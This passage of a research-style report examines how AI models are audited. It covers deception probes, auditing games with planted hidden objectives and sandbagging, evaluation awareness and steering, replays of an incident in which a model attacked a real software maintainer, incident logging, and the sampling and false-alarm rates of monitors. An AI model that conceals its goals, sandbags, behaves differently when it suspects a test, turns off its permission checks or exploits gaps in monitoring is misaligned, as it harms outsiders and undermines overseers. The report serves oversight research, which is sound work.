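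The answer also depends on how good the audit has to be. An auditor content with 0.85 could manage without hidden layers on all four models, given 3,000 transcripts. One who needed 0.95 could not do so on any of them, but would get there on all four with a single layer. A rule that fixed the required access by testing Gemma would be wrong for Qwen, which is why Goyal and colleagues want regulators to specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. (Computing cost is hardly an obstacle here: they recorded the activations for all 20,800 or so transcripts in 2.4 hours of processor time.)

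The experiment may understate the value of transcripts. By the time a probe had 3,000 of them, they covered every statement set aside for training, so the later ones mostly repeated those statements in new conversations. Transcripts with new statements might have helped more.

The black-box probe was also crude. Its input was a compressed count of the words in the question and reply, with no facts about places such as Bishkek to check the reply against. An auditor with an encyclopaedia could catch nearly all of these lies from the reply alone. The experiment fairly compares what small probes can extract from different signals, but it understates what a person or a capable language model could do with black-box access.

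That may help explain why other researchers have found a smaller advantage. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2026) measured how much a deception detector gains from access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues report that the paper's white-box probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

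An auditor can't use an encyclopaedia to catch a model lying about itself. *Liars' Bench* also includes cases in which a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denies it. In others, the model deliberately picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, or describes its character as the opposite of what it usually reports. Kretschmar and colleagues found that existing detectors systematically fail on some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone doesn't show that the model lied.

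Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on these cases without retraining them. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds.

Deeper access still helped with some unfamiliar lies. When Qwen falsely denied knowing something, the score rose from 0.63 with the reply text to 0.87 with all the hidden layers. Deeper access sometimes hurt on deliberately wrong multiple-choice answers. Llama's score fell from 0.57 with log-probabilities to 0.49, no better than guessing, once the hidden layers were added. More training transcripts also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 whenever the probe used the hidden layers.

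Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the order to deceive. The order was in the system prompt when they recorded the activations, so the hidden layers could carry traces of it even though the prompt itself was not part of the probe's input. Those traces would be absent in a model that lies without being told to. Scores on instructed lies are therefore weak evidence about a deployed model that deceives for some other reason, and an auditor who reports an AUROC of 0.99 should state which lies the probe was trained and tested on.

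### Searching for a fault nobody has named

All these probes addressed a specific question, but an auditor of a new model often does not know what might be wrong with it. Researchers study this harder problem with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team investigates without knowing what the fault is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential auditing experiment. The researchers taught a language model about errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that rate a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit such errors and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts through an API and did not discover it.

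This is the clearest experimental result in favour of deeper access, but it rests on a single unsuccessful team. The successful teams also had access to both the weights and the training data, so the game does not show whether either would have been enough alone. Searching the training data is outside-the-box access, which a developer could in principle grant while keeping the weights closed.

Auditors did much worse in a game led by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors can recognise sandbagging, where a model conceals its abilities during a test. The red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using many double negatives.

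The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying probes to the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagger they had missed but still got three of the five wrong.

Transcripts and prompts helped little because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated weaker models. Probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered the probes. Fine-tuning was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

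Fine-tuning access is therefore more useful for finding out what a model can do than for finding out whether it was hiding something. Even this conclusion is tentative, because Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice round. They also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms of its own accord.

### Automated auditors

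Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can compare tools over hundreds of attempts. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that replayed the game of Marks and colleagues. In one attempt, the agent used a tool that interprets activations, found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the model. The agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

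Anthropic found that tools for interpreting the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning, which fits the result with human teams. But Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so the agent's success rate may not be representative.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the same question on 56 models and found that deeper access did not give the best results. Each was a copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or inventing citations on AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each target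 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary chat it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones combined with a second model that wrote many varied prompts:

- Having the target continue raw text outside the chat format raised success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message gave 53.2%.
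- Forcing the first words of its reply gave 51.6%.

Without the second model's help, these tools did no better than chat. They still count as audit access because they are not available in a chat window, but a developer can grant them without revealing weights or activations.

White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models given the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, which had this stronger training and had learned its behaviour from example conversations, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

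Part of the trouble was that the agent used the evidence poorly. One model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A white-box tool showed that the model was representing programming-contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the models began admitting to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may narrow this gap. Their results show what a small model could do with these tools, but are weaker evidence of what a skilled interpretability researcher could do with the same access.

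Planting a fault by training a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly legible part of its internals, whereas a fault that arises in ordinary training may be spread more widely. That should, if anything, have favoured the white-box tools in *AuditBench*. Every target also had a fault, and *AuditBench* did not penalise the agent for wrong guesses. An auditor of a real model does not know whether it has a fault, and a false accusation has consequences. Taylor and colleagues did penalise false alarms, and their auditors accused every harmless model.

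Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, and got a better outcome. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher who normally does this job at the company had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly without examining their internals.

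The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but it lost those warnings when it combined thousands of results. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. In one, a model had written in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. An outside auditor who received only the summary report would have missed two saboteurs. The auditor would have needed the transcripts, including the reasoning, and time to read them, and access to activations would not have been the obvious remedy.

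The saboteurs were easy to catch in one respect, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide their sabotage or to recognise a test. All of them sometimes sabotaged work openly during the audit. The researcher's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that an audit would catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test.

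## Whether a model behaves the same under test and in use

Test results are evidence about a deployed model only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour differ between the two. The awareness is verbalised if the model writes that it might be in a test, usually in its chain of thought, and unverbalised if it can be detected only in the model's activations.

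A model that recognises a test but behaves as usual still gives an accurate result, so recognition alone does no harm. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a LessWrong contributor, calls this unchanged behaviour evaluation invariance. Researchers have measured how often models recognise tests much more than how much recognition affects their behaviour.

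### The argument from evaluation awareness to deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI developers, argues as follows:

1. Models can often tell a test from real use.
2. Some models behave better when they suspect a test.
3. A model can recognise a test without writing so, and its text alone will not reveal this.
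4. Auditors therefore need raw reasoning traces, activations, and a way to steer the model.

Apollo Research would itself receive this access, so the evidence for each step deserves a close look.

Models can almost certainly recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, against 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Judging by its reasoning, it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not raise the possibility unprompted. GPT-5.2 never wrote that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts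 as its developers intend) during mathematics and programming tests, though it did so in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal its developers did not intend.

Some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly edited o3's reasoning traces and measured how often it then acted covertly, for example by withholding relevant information. Removing reasoning about a possible test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because researchers can remove such reasoning only from traces that contain it. If so, removing it raised the rate in those traces to about the same level as in traces that had none originally.

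This is good evidence that what o3 wrote about being tested affected what it did next. But even with the inserted passages, o3 still acted covertly almost one time in five, so a test it recognised could still expose the fault. The experiment did not require access to activations or weights, but it did require permission to edit the chain of thought, which ordinary customers do not have.

Activations can reveal evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found verbalised evaluation awareness in 0.8% of cases for its model Claude Mythos Preview and unverbalised awareness in 6.5%. Anthropic used probes and a tool that translates activations into text. In other work, it used natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions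 showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the audited model had never mentioned it. Because training rewards the two models for accurate reconstruction, a description can sound plausible and still be wrong.

Anthropic's newer system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, point the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic called evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". The November card for Mythos 5.2, as cheema quotes it, uses a scale from 1 to 10. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (The scale measures something different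 from the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, so the two figures do not form a trend.)

cheema's complaint is that the card says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. That is a fair complaint. A reader learns that awareness of a test influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, but not whether the model would have chosen something worse without it.

### Steering a model away from the suspicion

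Steering could supply the missing comparison. In its simplest form, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ mainly in whether they look like tests. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction *v* associated with evaluation awareness. Then they run the real test and subtract some of that direction from the model's activations *h* at each step:

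*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. If the model behaves worse with the direction suppressed, its awareness of being tested was probably making it behave better in the test than it would in use.

Apollo Research reports that Anthropic suppressed such representations in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found "some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior". This supports the argument only weakly, because the direction may also capture other differences between the prompts, such as how tidy they are, and a strong enough push in any direction can make a model behave oddly. An auditor would want to compare the result with the effect of subtracting random directions of the same length.

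Apollo Research asks developers who steer their models in internal tests to offer outside evaluators a version with equivalent steering, which could run on the developer's servers. It also asks that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Both requests are reasonable, because if Anthropic thinks a test is more informative when the model's awareness of being tested is suppressed, an outsider who runs the same test without steering gets a less informative result.

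Apollo Research also goes further than its evidence. It says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, and should receive activations by default even where models rarely verbalise awareness. On that assumption, no black-box result could count against the need for deeper access. The o3 experiment supports a narrower rule of discounting good behaviour in a recognisable test and taking bad behaviour seriously.

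### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

Apollo Research's argument assumes that models act on what they believe about their situation, but an incident in July 2026 raises doubts about this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Its reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

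In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the session to test whether the mistaken description had caused the attack. When a long task outgrows a model's context window, software replaces the earlier material with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, changed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a second model with no internet access simulated the responses from the first model's tools. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

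After about four clarifications about the target, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run with all 16 in place. (Preparing a further attack counted as continuing.) Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack had much more effect, though it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 invalid justifications that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Most commonly, models took a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI too. In another justification, the date, 2026, was treated as evidence that the environment was artificial.

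If this diagnosis is right, persuading Mythos 5 that a test is real, whether by prompt or by steering, may not change what it does. Its reasoning text is also an unreliable guide to why it acted, although the researchers say they could not have analysed the incident without it. Some doubt remains about the replays because they were simulations, and a model that had silently recognised this would have been right to disbelieve the clarifications. The researchers relied on the chain of thought and the model's answers, which cannot rule out unverbalised recognition. Examining activations might have helped. However, the original attack took place on the real internet, so the simulation did not create the behaviour.

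The institute's analysis also distinguishes between a model suspecting that its surroundings are simulated and suspecting that its alignment is being tested. In the first case, the model may do things it would not do to real people, so the test exaggerates the danger. In the second, it may hold back, so the test understates the danger.

One experiment tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often, which complicates the comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but its figure is hard to interpret because it said in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated.

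Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the newer Anthropic models' improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Steering could help settle the question. If suppressing evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.1 brought the attacks back, the improvement would be partly an illusion. AISI's work therefore weakens Apollo Research's account of why models misbehave, at least for Mythos 5, but strengthens Apollo's case for letting auditors steer models.

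Models also mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use. In four further incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A developer therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real, since it may write the same thing in real use.

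Anthropic has become less confident since these incidents. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

A developer can test a model on real conversations instead of trying to hide the test from it. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden content to deceiving users about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is used to forecast the rate after release, and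 the developer can later check the forecast against real use.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The table compares signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 across real use, replay and two kinds of alignment test. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and metagaming is OpenAI's term for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the task.

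| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, labels the transcript an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Chain of thought mentions a possible alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| Chain of thought contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The model's text and its answers showed almost no sign that it distinguished replay from real use. The researchers did not report on its activations.

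The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Predictions from OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had provoked failures before, were correct in 7 of the 13. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Replay had the smaller error in 11 of all 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially.

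The least accurate replay forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found this behavior before GPT-5.1 was released. But for GPT-5.4, the replay method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, which they say they have since addressed.

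Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other things that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A GPT-5.4 judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

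Rare failures are a bigger problem. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095. Old conversations also may not test a new model's new abilities. The incident with Mythos 5 arose during a long, difficult task with unusual permissions, which a sample of ordinary chats is unlikely to include. Developers still need artificial tests for such situations, and a way to deal with evaluation awareness in those tests.

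Outside auditors face a further difficulty because the best material is private. The study used conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed, and showing them to anyone else would take a separate decision. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. For the categories that depend on reading the model's reasoning, withholding the chain of thought from the grader increased the error from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. So an auditor with only black-box access can make a rough forecast for ordinary chat, but checking its accuracy still requires the developer's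 figures.

The ministry would learn little about its drafting assistant from either source. OpenAI's study left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, and WildChat contains conversations between members of the public and much older models. The ministry's own records would be more useful. Before switching to a new version of the model, the ministry could test it on several hundred past requests and count the invented rulings, provided its software had logged the full text that the old version received.

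## What a log of a deployed model must record

A log helps detect problems only if someone monitors it, and an auditor can't check that monitoring later unless the monitor keeps a record. Three failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 illustrate these problems.

In one experiment, a group of Claude agents had to find training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook, and the researchers mostly watched automated scores. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, one agent wrote in the notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones. Other agents followed, and the scores still looked normal. The notebook contained everything needed to spot the problem, but nobody was reading it, and three days passed before someone wondered why progress was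 slow and opened it.

In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Neither logging nor monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, the company can't confirm this because it has no record to check.

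The third failure lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters that should stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on conversations with about 50,000 outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged messages. Anthropic could assess the damage only because it had kept the raw text of about 133 million exchanges. It had Claude Sonnet 5 review them, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately ask for harmful material. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If they had not known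 who produced each transcript, they would have had to read all 1,197 instead of 92.

### The fields and the questions they answer

Ezell and colleagues started with the possible causes of an incident and identified the records that would confirm them. An incident can result from how the developer built the system, from the circumstances in which someone used it, or from an error in handling the task, such as overlooking an input. In their scheme, the system prompt is evidence about the developer's design, and the user's prompt is evidence about the circumstances. The chain of thought, the model's actions and the timestamps can be evidence about all three causes. The table below is based on their list, but adds human overrides and gives filter decisions a separate row.

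| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| User's prompt, with files and retrieved passages | What did the model have to work from, and had anyone planted an instruction in it? |
| Output, as the model wrote it and as the user received it | Did the fault arise in the model or in later processing? |
| System prompt | Did a standing instruction cause the behaviour? |
| Versions of the model, scaffolding and safeguards | Did the fault begin with an update? |
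| Sampling settings | Can an investigator reproduce the session? |
| Chain of thought | Did the model notice the problem, misread it or plan around it? |
| Tool calls and results, with errors and network connections | What did the agent do, to which outside system, and what came back? |
| Timestamps | In what order did things happen, and when could someone have stepped in? |
| Session, account and agent identifiers | Which requests belong together, and which agent made them? |
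| Filter decisions | Did the safeguards run, and what did they decide? |
| Human overrides | Who approved, changed, dismissed or switched off what? |

The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less probable words, and the seed, a number that fixes its random choices. An investigator who reruns a session with different settings may get a correct answer and wrongly conclude that the fault is gone.

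The log should store the chain of thought separately from the actions, so that a reviewer can examine either one alone. Anthropic tested its monitor on a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when its input included the model's reasoning, in which the model described its surroundings as simulated, and about 50% without it. But reasoning was essential for catching an unreleased research model that had broken into a real company's system. In that case, the monitor reacted only to the places where the model had written about the harm it was causing, and not to the tool calls or results.

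The log should have an entry for every message a filter checks, including those it lets through. If the log contains only flags, a month without flags could mean harmless traffic or a broken filter. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that logging continue when someone turns off blocking, and that staff regularly send known violations through the filters to check that the filters still respond.

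The log must also record human decisions, because people can dismiss a correct warning. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An auditor can trace such a mistake only if the log records who dismissed the warning and why.

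No single party holds all these fields. For the ministry's drafting assistant, the ministry's software has the retrieved passages and the official's edits to the draft, while the developer has the raw chain of thought and the decisions of its own filters. An auditor can match the two sets of records only if both carry the same session identifier. OpenAI already lets users attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint so that its staff can find the logs. Both sets may lack some facts about tools. If an agent works through a web browser, for example, its log may consist of screenshots that do not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session.

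Public records of AI incidents contain almost none of the information a log must record. When Ezell and colleagues surveyed the main incident databases in 2025, the databases relied on news articles and voluntary reports. Researchers could use them to sort incidents by sector or type of harm, but could seldom establish a cause. For example, a database could list two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, even if the vehicle braked unexpectedly in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other. Ezell and colleagues want each incident report to include the exact version of the system and a redacted log, with the developer keeping the complete log for investigators who ask for it.

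### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

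The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic concedes that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, some time after the tests.

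The July review was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent search for the runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed some of them. Anthropic found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. One was an attack from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried to stop seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into an outsider's machine. The transcript recorded all eight attempts, but nobody examined it for seven months.

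Because the search had missed an incident, Anthropic searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. The set included all transcripts from the team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

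The scan caught all four known break-ins, which is good evidence that Anthropic's archive does not contain many more, but weaker evidence that it contains no others. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the scan. The first stage looked for internet access, so the result is little evidence about misconduct that stayed inside a test environment. The transcripts came from testing and training, so the scan did not check what customers' copies of Claude had done.

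In July, Anthropic tried to infer from the text of transcripts which runs had reached the internet. A network log tied to each run would have shown this directly and made much of that work unnecessary. The log would have to record actual connections, because the prompts for all four incidents stated that Claude had no internet access. Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reading them. He also asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. An auditor would need to know this before drawing any conclusion from a count of three.

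According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could search on this scale, and legal duties to report incidents begin only once a company knows about them. A developer that keeps poor records, or does not read them, therefore has to report fewer incidents.

### How many sessions an auditor must examine

Suppose a failure occurs independently in a fraction *p* of sessions. The chance that *n* sessions include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%,

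*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in one session in a million, an auditor needs about three million sessions, provided that the auditor recognises the failure on sight. With a detector that catches only half of the failures, the auditor needs about six million. By the same calculation, an auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand.

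How long this takes depends on how heavily people use the system. A developer with ten million sessions a day collects three million in about seven hours. If the ministry's officials draft 2,000 letters a day, they need about four years. With a 30-day log of 60,000 letters, the ministry can expect to see failures that occur at least once in 20,000 letters. To find rarer failures, it would have to pool its records with other customers', so in practice the developer or a regulator has to look for them.

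Random sampling is a poor way to find a few incidents in a large archive. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review contained an attack. A reviewer picking runs at random, without repeats, would have needed to read about 55,000 of them, or 39%, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Choosing where to look helps far more. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, in environments that should have been sealed off from the internet. A reviewer who checked a few runs from each such environment for outside connections might have found the misconfiguration in an afternoon.

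It also matters whether a monitor samples whole runs or individual requests. The most aggressive Opus 4.7 run lasted more than 2,000 actions, about 150 of them on the real company the model had mistaken for its target. Sampling 0.2% of individual requests would have had about a 26% chance of drawing at least one of those 150. Sampling 0.2% of whole runs would have had only a 0.2% chance of drawing this one, but the reviewer would then have seen what led to those actions.

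Anthropic monitors different parts of its staff's traffic at different rates. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor covers every output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Another covers both prompts and outputs, for 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. Varying the rates makes sense if the company knows which traffic is most dangerous, but its cybersecurity tests show that it can be wrong about that.

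### False alarms and the people who check them

Monitoring every transcript is likely to produce more flags than anyone can check. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts would raise about 481,000 false flags across 481 million of them. If the archive also contained the seven attacking runs and the detector flagged them all, about one flag in 69,000 would be correct.

Anthropic's researchers read roughly 50 suspicious sessions a week from the internal monitors, so they would need 185 years to read 481,000. The company therefore puts a second automated stage between the monitors and the researchers. According to the figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, which would reduce 481,000 to 2,600, or a year's reading. But in two cases it also discarded most of the correct warnings. An auditor should therefore ask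 to see a random sample of the flags the second stage discarded, since its mistakes can't be found by checking only the flags that reached staff.

Anthropic also wants "eyes on everything", meaning central logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for problems. Checking all of the traffic now sampled at 0.2% would produce 500 times as many false alarms. The company would need a much more precise detector or many more reviewers, or it would have to leave some flags unread.

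False alarm rates also depend on the traffic. The cyber filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents it found in July, but instructions describing an attack exercise triggered them before the model had done anything. The filters flag so much ordinary cybersecurity testing that Anthropic does not use them during such testing. A detector's error rate on customers' everyday chats would not have predicted that many false alarms.

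To measure the rate, auditors need sessions that people have already checked. METR (2025) had begun to use language models as monitors but had no such collection to test them on, so it built MALT, a set of manually reviewed agent transcripts. It includes examples of cheating and sandbagging, along with many confirmed harmless runs for comparison. By the 3/*p* rule, an auditor needs about 3,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million, which is too many to label by hand.

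### What to keep, and for how long

Developers can keep every session for a limited time, keep a random sample, or save a session only when something triggers a recording. Each choice makes some later audits impossible.

| Design | Audits it allows | Audits it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Full retention for a fixed period | Reconstructing any session; searching for a fault that nobody suspected at the time; linking requests over several weeks | Anything that comes to light after the period ends |
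| Random sample of 1% | Estimating how often common faults occur; comparing versions | Most investigations of a particular complaint; searches for rare events; tracing an attack spread over separate requests |
| Event-triggered capture | Detailed study of failures that the trigger recognises | Measuring how often failures occur; finding those that the trigger missed |
| No retention | Checks on live traffic only | Any later examination of what was said or done |

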